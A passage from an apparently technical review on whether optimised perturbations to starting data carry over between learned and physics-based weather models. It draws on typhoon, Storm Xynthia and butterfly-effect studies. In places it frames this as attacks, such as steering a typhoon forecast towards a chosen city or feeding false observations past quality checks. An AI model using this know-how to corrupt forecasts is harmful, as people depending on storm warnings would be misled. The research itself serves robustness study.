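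- Within about 400 km of the centre, colder air to the south and outward-flowing winds weaken the storm and slow its northward movement.
- About 800 km to the north-west, warmer air over the South China Sea probably lowers the pressure near the surface and draws the storm towards it.
- About 600 km to the north and west, clockwise winds strengthen the edge of the subtropical high, the large area of high pressure that steers typhoons in this region. They also weaken Typhoon Conson, which lay to the west.
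- Over western China, southerly winds weaken a trough in the mid-latitude westerlies that would have helped to carry Chanthu north.

With this perturbation, the predicted storm keeps moving west and makes landfall in southern China. After a day, the pressure surfaces in both models have risen north-east of the typhoon and fallen south-west of it. By day five, the differences form a chain of waves from South China to the North Pacific.

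Pu and colleagues inferred the mechanism from maps of the perturbation and its growth, but one can usually find a plausible explanation in such maps. They also tested it more directly by applying the perturbation separately in the core, the near surroundings and the rest of the region. The outermost part moved Chanthu most, as the proposed mechanism would suggest. The whole perturbation moved it much further than any one part, so the effect depends on several weather systems changing together.

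For the track, the transfer ratio is close to 1, with a slightly smaller energy difference in the box in WRF than in FuXi. The similar westward tracks are better evidence of transfer than this agreement in energy, because the box extends only about 550 km from its centre to each side. Once both models have moved the typhoon 1,400 km away, the energy in the box mainly reflects the typhoon's absence, whatever route it took.

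Ueyama and colleagues warn that a physics-based model may quickly damp a perturbation whose wind, temperature and pressure are out of balance. Pu and colleagues changed wind and temperature without changing surface pressure, and the perturbation still grew in WRF. A physics-based model may adjust more easily to broad patterns than to the changes Ueyama and colleagues made around a single rainstorm.

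### Noise, mixtures and old forecast errors

Pu and colleagues compared the CNOP with three alternatives in FuXi and WRF: random noise, mixtures of the CNOP with noise, and lagged-forecast errors. A lagged-forecast error is the difference between a FuXi forecast made 36 hours earlier and the analysis at the starting time. The CNOP produced the largest energy difference in both models.

The noise was a weak control because it was independent from one grid point to the next. As in the earlier linear example, even a perturbation that transfers poorly can easily have a larger effect than such noise.

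The mixtures of CNOP and noise are hardly a stricter test. Pu and colleagues scaled them to the same total size as the pure CNOP, so adding noise meant removing some of the CNOP. If noise barely grows, a mixture will grow less than the pure CNOP in any model where the CNOP grows reasonably well, even if a different perturbation would grow faster.

Lagged-forecast errors are the most informative of the three because they have broad, realistic patterns tied to that day's weather. Pu and colleagues do not say whether they scaled these errors to the size of the CNOP. Errors that have grown for 36 hours are normally larger than analysis errors, so without scaling, the CNOP's advantage would be more impressive. But unlike the CNOP, the lagged errors were not optimised to affect one typhoon five days later. Testing a smooth perturbation optimised for a different typhoon, and moved to the same position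 relative to this storm, would show how much of the effect in WRF depends on the details of that day's weather.

### Other sizes and forecast periods

The search gave quite different patterns for Chanthu when Pu and colleagues changed the size limit. The table shows four of the six limits they tried and the day-five track shift in FuXi for each.

| Limit (m²/s²) | Extent of the perturbation | Track shift |
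|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | mostly within 600 km of the typhoon | under 400 km |
| 0.4 | from the core to over 2,000 km away | over 1,400 km |
| 0.8 | further into the mid-latitudes over western China | about 1,600 km |
| 1.6 | as far as a low-pressure system near 45°N | larger still |

Raising the perturbation energy from 0.1 to 0.4 only doubles the typical wind and temperature change, because energy depends on the square of the change, but the track shift more than triples. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 adds much less to the shift. The response is far from linear, so one transfer ratio cannot describe all perturbation sizes.

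At every size, the CNOP grew more than noise and mixtures in both models, and larger perturbations pushed the typhoon further west in both. In image classifiers, by contrast, Crawford and colleagues found that many of the smallest perturbations affected only the network they were computed for. But even the smallest limit in the typhoon experiment, 0.05 m²/s², allows changes about a third as large as the typical analysis error, while the attacks on GenCast were at most about 7% as large as the error of a short forecast. If those two errors are roughly comparable, the smallest typhoon perturbation was about five times as large as the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation as small as those attacks would carry over to WRF.

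The effect of a perturbation also depends on the forecast period it is optimised for. When Pu and colleagues optimised for 24 hours, the changes clustered around the storm's centre and altered winds by more than 2 metres per second in places. They pushed the storm north for about two days, then the track drifted back towards the original. A perturbation optimised for 72 hours stayed mainly in the tropics and pushed the storm west for three days. Only the perturbation optimised for five days substantially changed the distant mid-latitudes. Each perturbation displaced the typhoon most at the lead time it was optimised for, and the CNOPs for every period grew more than noise and mixtures in both FuXi and WRF.

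### All twelve typhoons

The other typhoons date from 2020 to 2023, outside FuXi's training period. Pu and colleagues used the 0.4 limit and the five-day period for all 12 storms. Across these storms, the CNOP again produced larger energy differences in both models than noise, mixtures and lagged-forecast errors did. However, this result only ranks the perturbations, and one can still rank first in WRF after losing much of its effect.

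The perturbation patterns varied greatly between storms. For Typhoon Maysak, the perturbation covered both the core and areas more than 2,000 km away, and the outer part affected the track most. For Typhoon Chan-hom, the perturbation was close to the core. Its effects grew, spread into the westerlies and altered a trough, which carried the storm east.

*Influence of region-dependent error growth* (Feng, Judt and colleagues, 2024) also studied Chan-hom, using ensembles from HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model derived from WRF. It found that errors in the inner core and outer rainbands led to much larger track errors than errors in the surroundings. FuXi's gradient therefore pointed to the same part of the storm as the HWRF ensembles. The two papers share an author, Jie Feng, but that does not weaken the comparison much, since the ensembles came first and did not involve FuXi.

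### Is the perturbation optimal in WRF?

Pu and colleagues searched for the fastest-growing error, the CNOP, only in FuXi. In WRF they showed that it grows faster than the alternatives they tried, but some other perturbation of the same size might grow much faster there. Their conclusion that the comparison in WRF confirms the CNOP's "physical optimality" is therefore too strong.

The missing control is WRF's own CNOP, which is feasible to compute for short periods. Niu (2025), in *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting*, used WRF's adjoint to compute one for Typhoon Yagi over 48 hours on a 27 km grid. Pu and colleagues already have a 48-hour CNOP for Chanthu from FuXi. Computing a CNOP for the same case in WRF, then running both perturbations in WRF, would show how close the effect of FuXi's comes to the maximum.

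A five-day search would need another method, and one developed for Pangu-Weather might work. Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of "Pangu-Weather" in Bay of Bengal storm track forecasts*, had no gradient for that model. They searched for the best weighted combination of 50 perturbations from ECMWF's ensemble, and estimated the gradient by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the forecast. In WRF, this would take about 51 forecasts per round. The search would find the best perturbation only among those combinations, but if it grew more than the one from FuXi, that would refute the claim of optimality.

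The WRF runs were regional, which also limits how far the result extends. If the runs with and without the perturbation used the same data at the edges of the region, the differences between them would shrink near those edges, so a global physics-based model might show more growth or a different track.

The other limitation is that both models forecast these typhoons well. Pu and colleagues chose strong, long-lived storms with varied tracks, and they regard an accurate unaltered forecast as essential for studying error growth. The average track error on day five was 272 km for FuXi and 364 km for WRF, compared with 382 km for the IFS. When two models agree on the steering winds, the same perturbation acts on similar weather in both. It might transfer less well for storms on which the models disagree, which are the storms for which forecasters most need to compare models.

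Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that a perturbation found with a learned model can exploit a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. A perturbation that exploited an error FuXi learned from ERA5, or one caused by its network design, should have had little effect in WRF. FuXi and WRF could still share a weakness, for example because both grids are too coarse to represent a typhoon's core properly. That would matter more for Chan-hom than for Chanthu, whose track depended mainly on distant weather systems.

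### Sensitive areas for extra observations

If the sensitive areas that CNOPs identify in a learned model are also sensitive in a physics-based model, a weather service could use the learned model to quickly choose where to take extra measurements before a typhoon, then use those measurements in the physics-based model.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2025) assumed that transfer would not work in the other direction. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill Through Assimilating Target Observation*, they wrote that areas identified with physics-based models are unsuitable for learned models, and they built a system that uses FuXi at every stage. For 11 typhoon forecasts, they simulated extra observations from ERA5 and compared different places to put them. The table shows the average reduction in track error over the first 24 hours.

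| Placement of observations | Reduction in track error |
|---|---|
| In the sensitive area | 56% |
| Same number, at random across the region | 46% |
| Same number, outside the sensitive area | 27% |
| Full grid, about 17 times as many | 53% |

The sensitive area clearly matters in FuXi, although placing the extra observations randomly did nearly as well. Li and colleagues did not test the observations in a physics-based model. The WRF results make it more plausible that observations in the same areas would help there, but do not establish it, because an area can be sensitive in both models even if one model's data assimilation system makes poor use of the observations.

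Niu did test extra observations in a largely physics-based system. Its core is the Shanghai Typhoon Model, a version of WRF, with wind and temperature patterns wider than 1,000 km steered towards FuXi's forecast. For Typhoon Yagi in 2024, satellite data from the sensitive area alone gave a better track forecast overall than all the satellite data, and denser data from that area improved the track further. But Niu used WRF's adjoint to find the sensitive area, because FuXi's source code was not available. The experiment, which covers only one storm, therefore shows that such areas can be useful in a physics-based model but does not show whether a learned model can find them.

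### Why transfer looks stronger than between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather

The perturbations transferred surprisingly well from FuXi, a learned model, to the physics-based WRF, given that Vonich and Hakim's corrections lost most of their benefit between two learned models. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

One possible explanation is that Pu and colleagues smoothed the gradient, removing the fine detail that a search can most easily use to exploit one model's quirks. Smoothing is unlikely to be enough on its own. In their 2026 experiments, Vonich and Hakim penalised fine-grained noise in the corrections, but the transfer ratio was still only 0.17 when nearly all the correction went into the starting data. Their penalty was mild, though, and may have left more detail than a cut-off at 200 km would.

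Perturbation size probably explains even less, because the typhoon perturbations and the corrections are both about as large as the error of an analysis. Size may explain why a typhoon perturbation would transfer better than an attack, which has to stay much smaller to avoid detection.

The target may matter more. A correction has to improve the global forecast for up to 14 days, which may take fine adjustments that suit only GraphCast, whereas the typhoon search had to change the forecast in one box on one day. A typhoon largely follows the broad winds around it, which FuXi and WRF both represent well, and a modest change in those winds can send it towards a different coast. The perturbation that sent Hurricane Fiona to the US coast in three versions of NeuralGCM worked in a similar way.

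The most important difference between the two experiments may be their measures of success. Vonich and Hakim counted only changes that brought Pangu-Weather's forecast closer to ERA5, whereas Pu and colleagues counted any difference from the unaltered forecast. Part of the contrast in results could therefore disappear if both experiments used the same measure.

Vonich and Hakim could check this with forecasts they have already run, by comparing how far each correction moved the forecasts of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. For the typhoons, the equivalent check would be to correlate the maps of forecast differences in FuXi and WRF for each storm. If the correlation were high for all 12, the more lenient measure would not explain the strong transfer. Growth in any direction is enough for an attacker who only wants a typhoon forecast to be wrong, but one who wants the false landfall at a particular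 city also needs the directions to match, as they did for Chanthu.

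## Sensitivity in physics-based models: Storm Xynthia and ECMWF's IFS

Pu and colleagues showed that perturbations computed on FuXi also move typhoons in WRF, but they did not compute WRF's own gradient. Comparing two models' gradients is another way to study transfer, because a small perturbation should transfer well between models with similar gradients. Researchers have made this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010, and for other cases. They wanted to know whether learned models respond realistically to changes in their starting data, and were not testing attacks.

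### Adjoint models and singular vectors

Meteorologists used adjoint models to compute optimised perturbations long before learned weather models existed. The adjoint works back through a forecast to find the gradient. Its forward counterpart, the tangent linear model, multiplies a small change d by the derivative matrix of each time step in turn. Clouds and convection are hard to linearise because they can switch on and off abruptly, so many adjoints simplify or omit them. In *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, Errico (1997) judged the linear approximation useful for changes about as large as the uncertainty in the starting data, at least for larger weather systems in which moist processes do not dominate.

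The adjoint finds the best perturbation for one chosen feature. Singular vectors are the changes that grow most in any direction, and the leading one is the linear version of the CNOP. If A is the product of all the step matrices, the leading singular vector is the d that maximises

‖Ad‖ / ‖d‖

It is also the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find it by repeatedly running a change forward with the tangent linear model and back with the adjoint. Each round trip multiplies the change by AᵀA, so the fastest-growing pattern gradually dominates.

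Suppose the atmosphere consisted of two quantities. Over the forecast, a change in either quantity persists, and a change in the second also adds twice its value to the first. Among changes of length 1, (0.38, 0.92) grows the most, to 2.41, while (0.92, −0.38) shrinks to 0.41. A random change is a mixture of the two, so it grows less than the first. Which change grows the most also depends on how size is measured. If the size limit counts the second quantity ten times as heavily, the change that grows the most lies almost entirely in the first quantity and hardly grows.

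ECMWF adopted singular vectors in the 1990s to create the different starting states of its ensemble, and was still using them when Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) published *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*. An ensemble has too few members to sample every possible error, so it makes sense to concentrate on errors that will grow. Their exact initial shape matters less in an ensemble, as long as they develop into realistic forecast errors.

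Singular vectors can be approximated without an adjoint. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, did this for Pangu-Weather using only ordinary forecasts. They began with eight patterns of random noise, ran the model from each, and used the forecast differences to construct new patterns orthogonal to the earlier ones. After twelve rounds they had 96 patterns, from which they computed the fastest-growing combinations.

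They repeated this every day for three months, starting from the German weather service's ICON analyses. The resulting perturbations mainly changed the temperature near the ground and the winds in the jet streams, and they grew from the first day. Random noise shrank at first and took about four days to regain its original size. Winkler and Denhard did not run the perturbations in the physics-based ICON model. Their method would work with that model too, so someone could compute singular vectors for both models from the same analysis and then run each model with the other's vectors.

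### Storm Xynthia

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues computed a gradient for Xynthia with SFNO, an ERA5-trained successor to FourCastNet. They compared it with a gradient that James Doyle and colleagues had computed with the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional physics-based model, and published in 2014. In both cases J was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast.

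The two models' gradients have very similar patterns. Both models' moisture gradients are large along a narrow filament of moist air inside an atmospheric river, a long band of moisture that stretched from the Azores towards Iberia. The storm's winds strengthen when the filament is moister and the air on either side is drier. The temperature gradients follow the same band. In both models, the gradients for the north–south wind form an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal, where a trough was approaching.

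There were also some differences:

- SFNO's patterns are coarser and have lower peaks, although its grid is finer than the 45 km grid used for the COAMPS maps.
- SFNO's winds near the surface depend on humidity high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason.
- SFNO responds most strongly to the height of the pressure surfaces. COAMPS does not take height as an input but derives it from other variables.

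Baño-Medina and colleagues then turned the gradient into a perturbation about as large as the usual analysis error, which they took to be at most about 1 metre per second in wind and 1 °C in temperature. Adding it to SFNO's starting data raised the kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay by up to 70 m²/s², enough to strengthen a wind from 20 to about 23 metres per second. Subtracting it reduced the energy by about as much. This symmetry suggests that the linear approximation still held fairly well after 36 hours. COAMPS had responded similarly to its own perturbations, though with larger changes in surface pressure.

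They also moved the perturbation 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, and in both cases it had almost no effect on the forecast. The shifted perturbation is just as smooth as the original, so the perturbation's effect evidently depends on its position in the weather pattern.

The agreement between SFNO and COAMPS is good evidence of a real sensitivity. COAMPS did not learn from ERA5 and started from a US analysis, so an error in ERA5 is unlikely to explain the shared pattern. But the comparison is only visual, and it pairs some variables with rough equivalents, such as relative humidity with specific humidity. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although Baño-Medina and colleagues point out that it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

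More importantly for transfer, each model ran only its own perturbation. Moving SFNO's perturbation to COAMPS would lose the changes in height, because COAMPS has no input for them. SFNO depends heavily on height, so those changes might account for much of the perturbation's effect.

### How well other gradients agree

Before researchers compared gradients, they tested learned models with simple, hand-designed disturbances. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from average weather with local disturbances added. The disturbances spread outwards much as they do in the atmosphere, although the researchers had expected the weather to change all over the world at once, since nothing in the model's training prevents this. A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started more than about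 5 hPa below normal. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, the storm decayed. They judged these results against theory and observations and did not repeat the experiments in a physics-based model.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found more problems by comparing GraphCast's gradients with those of MPAS-A, a physics-based global model, over six hours. They computed how the temperature at one point in the core of a jet stream depended on earlier conditions. In MPAS-A it depended on the temperature upstream, as expected in such a strong wind, but in GraphCast it depended only on the earlier temperature at exactly the same point. For wind, GraphCast had a realistic upstream pattern, but with noise and another spike at the original point. A programming error is unlikely, because GraphCast's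 adjoint and tangent linear model were consistent to 15 digits.

The spike may come from GraphCast's design. The network predicts how the weather will change over six hours and adds this to its input. If the prediction doesn't respond to an isolated perturbation at one grid point, the addition copies that perturbation into the forecast.

GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A. Some of this difference may come from the physics-based adjoint, which omits convection and other small-scale processes through which moisture affects the weather. NeuralGCM, which is partly physics-based, had a more realistic upstream pattern than GraphCast but was noisy at some heights.

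The agreement seems to be better over longer periods and larger areas. In the workshop slides *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of at least 0.7 between learned and physics-based gradients in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. If that figure covered all the input variables, a small perturbation computed on the learned model would have roughly 70% of the effect of the physics-based model's own best perturbation. Doyle and Lloveras do not specify which variables it covers, and a correlation for one variable would be much weaker evidence of transfer.

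Doyle and Lloveras also computed a correction to GraphCast's five-day forecast of Storm Pedro, which hit western Europe in February 2026. The correction's patterns tilt against the wind with height, as patterns from adjoints do. They consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more, but the comparison with an adjoint covers only about two days. For longer forecasts, they judge the gradients by whether the perturbations grow in a physically reasonable way.

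Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made a more exact comparison in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below and trained four kinds of neural network on the results. They set J to the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead and compared each network's gradient with the adjoint of the same simulation. Any mismatch therefore came from the networks, not from differences in variables or grids.

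The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the transfer ratio for a small perturbation computed on the network and moved to the simulation. If c is the cosine between the two gradients and r is the length of the network's gradient divided by that of the true gradient, the squared relative error of the network's gradient is 1 + r² − 2rc. We solve for r and then calculate the transfer ratio as c/r.

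| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine with true gradient | Relative error of gradient | Estimated transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But perturbations from the second most accurate network would lose about 85% of their effect in the simulation. Its gradient is about twice as long as the true one and points mostly in other directions. Much of what a search found would therefore be specific to the network. AFNO, the design used in the original FourCastNet, forecasts slightly less well but has a more realistic gradient.

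This system is much simpler than the atmosphere, and the ratios for real weather models will differ. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a perturbation will transfer between two models just because they have similar accuracy.

### Key analysis errors

The corrections known in the 1990s as "key analysis errors" came from work on the IFS. Florence Rabier and colleagues introduced the method in 1996 with a single step along the gradient, and Klinker and colleagues (1998), in *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors Using the Adjoint Technique*, repeated the step several times. The corrections sometimes greatly improved forecasts, well beyond the two days for which they were optimised. In a case over North America, three steps also brought the analysis closer to the observations, suggesting that the method had found real errors.

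Isaksen and colleagues tested this on two months of forecasts from the winter of 2001–02, using three measures of the perturbation's size. The first was energy, much as in the typhoon experiment. The second weighted each change by the expected error of the short-range forecast (the matrix B used in data assimilation), and the third by the estimated error of the analysis.

In one forecast, temperatures east of Japan were wrong by up to 12 °C after two days, and a change of only 1.2 °C over Japan two days earlier was enough to correct them. The energy measure produced a change with fine ripples, while the other two measures produced broad, smooth patterns. In some places, including eastern Japan, the changes had opposite signs. All three changes improved the forecasts for days two to seven by about the same amount.

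Isaksen and colleagues then compared the first 24 hours of the forecasts with measurements from aircraft, balloons, satellites and ground stations. For about the first 12 hours, forecasts from the "corrected" analyses were further from the measurements than ordinary forecasts were. The differences were small, but with around 100,000 observations an hour for some instruments, most were statistically significant. The team concluded that the perturbations were "artificial adjustments to the initial state" rather than observable errors.

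The sensitivities themselves may still have been real. The forecast east of Japan may depend on the temperature over Japan even if the analysis there was accurate. An attacker needs only the sensitivity, so a perturbation that fails as a correction can still transfer well as an attack.

The experiment also makes gradients harder to compare between models. Quite different perturbations produced similar improvements in the same model, so two models' optimised perturbations might differ only because the researchers measured perturbation size differently. A perturbation from GraphCast could have a large effect in the IFS without resembling the IFS's own best perturbation.

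### Starting one model from another's analysis

Vonich and Hakim summarise the experiments that ran one centre's model from another's analysis as showing that errors that vary from case to case come mostly from the starting data, and persistent biases mostly from the model. Magnusson and colleagues' results only partly fit this, since sharing a model mattered more over the United States.

Such an experiment in effect adds a large, unoptimised perturbation, which is the difference between the two analyses. Other centres' models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, so useful information evidently survives the conversion between systems. Optimised perturbations may not survive it as well, because a search on a learned model, unlike the data assimilation that produces a complete analysis, need not keep wind, temperature and pressure consistent with each other.

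### What a test in the IFS would need

None of the attacks on learned models described so far was tested in the IFS, and there seems to be no published experiment that does so. The closest is the typhoon experiment with WRF, whose aim was to find fast-growing errors. The IFS would be a good target because ECMWF already has an adjoint of it for 4D-Var. An experimenter could use the adjoint to compute the IFS's own best perturbation for a forecast of a day or two, which would serve as a control that most transfer experiments have lacked.

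It would be best to convert only the perturbation (the difference between the altered and unaltered data) and add it to the IFS's own analysis. The analysis would then keep its fine detail and the variables that learned models lack, such as cloud water and soil moisture.

Pangu-Weather has 13 vertical levels, the highest at 50 hPa (about 20 km up), while the version of the IFS that produced ERA5 has 137. The experimenter would have to interpolate between Pangu-Weather's levels and decide how quickly the perturbation should fade out above them. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) describes a data assimilation system that passes perturbations between GraphCast and MPAS. Its developers avoided part of the problem by giving MPAS a coarse 120 km grid and a top at 22.6 km, close to GraphCast's. The experimenter could also run the IFS on a coarser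 grid, but the result would then be less informative about the operational forecast.

Height is harder to convert because the IFS calculates the height of its pressure surfaces from surface pressure, temperature and humidity, so an experimenter cannot change height on its own. Raising the 500 hPa surface by 5 metres without moving the 850 hPa surface requires warming the air between them by about 0.3 °C. If a perturbation from a learned model raises the surface without warming the air, the experimenter must either drop the height change or add the required warming. Either choice alters the perturbation and adds to the conversion loss.

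A perturbation's wind and pressure changes also have to match. Outside the tropics, large-scale winds blow nearly along the height contours of a pressure surface, at a speed proportional to the surface's slope. At 45° latitude, a slope of 5 metres over 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of about half a metre per second. If a perturbation creates the slope without the wind, air starts to flow towards the lower side, and part of the perturbation radiates away as waves. Narrow changes in temperature or pressure lose most of their strength this way, while narrow changes in wind tend to last longer.

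Learned models can cope with large imbalances. In one test of Pangu-Weather, Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 metres over the north-west Pacific without changing any other variable. After an hour, air was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. After six hours, the wind had turned almost parallel to the contours and the dip was only 58 metres deep. They doubt that a physics-based model could run this test without modification, because the imbalance would set off rapid oscillations. A search on Pangu-Weather could therefore find an unbalanced perturbation that works well in that model but largely disappears in the IFS within hours.

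One remedy is to make the search favor balanced perturbations. When Isaksen and colleagues used the matrix B to measure perturbation size, the resulting perturbations looked much like the adjustments that data assimilation makes, because B describes how errors in wind, temperature and pressure are normally correlated. An attack with a size limit based on B should transfer more easily to the IFS, though it might have less effect in the source model.

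Finally, the experimenter has to choose whether to alter the analysis or the observations that go into it. Altering the analysis is simpler and tests only whether the two models respond alike. Altering the observations is closer to a real attack, but data assimilation would dilute the false values, and quality checks might reject some of them.

If a small change δy in the observations changes the analysis by Kδy, where K is a matrix that depends on B and R, the gradient with respect to the observations is

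∂J/∂y = Kᵀ ∂J/∂x

Weather services already use adjoints to measure how much individual observations affect a forecast, as *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains. An experimenter could combine ∂J/∂x from GraphCast with Kᵀ from ECMWF's system to find the most effective false observations, then run the full assimilation and forecast with them. If altering the analysis directly diverted a storm in the IFS forecast but altering the observations did not, the protection would come from data assimilation, not the physics-based model.

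## The same small perturbation in physics-based and learned models

Until someone tests a perturbation from a learned model in the IFS, experiments in the opposite direction offer some guidance. Several teams have started physics-based and learned models from almost identical initial conditions to see whether small differences grow in the same way. The differences were random or resembled ordinary analysis errors, so none of the experiments tested an adversarial attack. Differences about as large as a typical analysis error grow at similar rates in both kinds of model, but differences a thousand times smaller grow explosively in physics-based models, while learned models either show no such growth or produce it from rounding errors.

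### The butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, every small error grows at the same rate. If errors double once a day, each tenfold cut in the initial error adds 3.3 days of useful forecast, so better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely.

The atmosphere seems to have a firmer limit, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, because errors grow faster in smaller features. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an error takes 5 days to spread from features 1,000 km wide to features 2,000 km wide, and that the time halves whenever the widths halve. An error that starts in 500 km features then needs 7.5 days to reach the 2,000 km ones, and one that starts in 250 km features needs 8.75 days. The total never exceeds 10 days, however small the first features are.

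In physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow first in thunderstorms and other areas where condensing water releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts that started almost the same can have completely different cloud patterns. The differences then spread outward, partly with the air that flows out of cloud tops, and eventually shift whole weather systems.

### Tests on learned models

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model ICON. Selz and Craig ran ICON on a 20 km grid and on a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The forecasts began on 26 June 2021, during strong thunderstorms over North America, and differed only by samples of ECMWF's estimated analysis error. They used these samples at full size and at 0.1% of full size in Pangu-Weather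 and the coarser ICON, but only at 0.1% in the finer ICON.

The sum of the variances of the two wind components at about 9 km altitude measures how far the forecasts diverged. In the 2.5 km version of ICON, this sum rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Because variance is a squared quantity, the wind differences grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of a typical analysis error to nearly a third of one. Pangu-Weather showed no such rapid growth.

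In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig applied the 0.1% perturbations to six learned or partly learned models and to ICON at four resolutions. The perturbations grew rapidly at first even in ICON's 80 km version, whose forecasts are about as smooth as those of most learned models. Results for the learned models were mixed, and for some models they depended on the type of processor. The table compares results from graphics processors (GPUs), on which learned models normally run, with results from ordinary processors (CPUs). SFNO is also known as FourCastNet V2.

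| Model | Rapid early growth on a GPU | Rapid early growth on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | none | none |
| Aurora | none | not tested |
| SFNO | weak | none |
| NeuralGCM | yes | none |
| GraphCast | strongest | yes, but differences about five times smaller |
| GenCast | weak | not tested |

Where a learned model did show rapid growth, the differences looked like noise spread over the globe, whereas in ICON they were concentrated where it was raining. After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in all the models, so the learned models do reproduce the slower growth of errors in large weather systems.

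Physics-based and learned models may respond differently to perturbations as small as those used in attacks. In ICON, perturbations began to grow faster only when they were smaller than about 10% of the analysis error. The attacks on GenCast were probably below that threshold and the typhoon perturbations well above it. This is another reason not to extend the typhoon result to attacks.

### Rounding errors that look like growth

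Selz and Craig think the noise comes from the reduced numerical precision that learned models use on GPUs. Every calculation rounds its result, and these rounding errors can be larger than the perturbation being tested. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different results each time, so two runs from identical data can diverge.

TF32, a fast number format on recent GPUs, keeps about three significant digits, compared with about seven in ordinary single precision. Rounding to TF32 can change a wind of 30 metres per second by up to 0.008 metres per second. If the analysis error is 1 metre per second, a perturbation 0.1% as large is 0.001 metres per second, which is smaller than the possible rounding change. This comparison is only illustrative because the networks work with rescaled numbers.

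The noise can even make a model seem to have a physical limit on predictability that it lacks. Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts with ten perturbation sizes to test whether ever smaller initial errors would keep extending the useful forecast. ICON's limit was 12 to 13 days, while Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. GraphCast appeared to have a limit of about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU, but a physical limit would not depend on the processor.

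Rounding probably matters little for the attacks on GenCast if they were about 7% of the forecast error. GenCast's growth rate began to rise only when perturbations were smaller than about 0.5% of the analysis error, and Selz and Craig are unsure whether that rise is significant. If the attacks were only 0.25% of the forecast error, as the stricter reading of their size limit implies, rounding could matter more.

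### Why learned models lack the rapid growth

Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. Analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the 0.1% perturbations, so a model trained on them cannot learn how such small differences grow. Training to reduce average error also makes the model more likely to give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation, that the training data leave out small, fast features. They tested it on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with eight slow variables, X, and 32 fast variables, Y, attached to each. With their settings, each slow variable follows

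dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The first term exchanges energy between neighbours, the second damps the variable, and 20 is a constant push. The sum is the effect of the fast variables, which change about ten times as quickly.

The team trained networks of identical design to minimise the same squared error, and varied only the training data. Networks trained on just the slow variables, at intervals of ten time steps, forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. In networks trained on every variable at every time step, small perturbations grew rapidly, and smaller ones grew faster. These networks had about seven times as much error in their forecasts of the slow variables as the first group.

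These training data contained no analysis errors, so missing detail alone can remove the butterfly effect. Analysis errors may still contribute in models trained on ERA5. The missing detail also explains the "predicting the past" in the paper's title. A network trained on ERA5 could reconstruct weather up to 6.5 days back and forecast it up to 9.1 days ahead, whereas physical equations with friction break down almost immediately when run backwards.

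Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour at a time. Tiny perturbations grew much faster in the 1-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. To rule out rounding noise, they used single precision with TF32 switched off and confirmed that runs without a perturbation stayed identical. Switching TF32 on made the differences grow noticeably faster.

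Even so, the hourly version's growth may not be the real butterfly effect. The growth was not always strongest where it rained, and the smallest features eventually varied more than physical limits allow. Some of the growth near the poles probably came from instability. The results still show that a perturbation's effect in Pangu-Weather depends on the version. Vonich and Hakim's gate ran Pangu-Weather in one-day steps, so it would probably have missed much of the growth that shorter steps produce.

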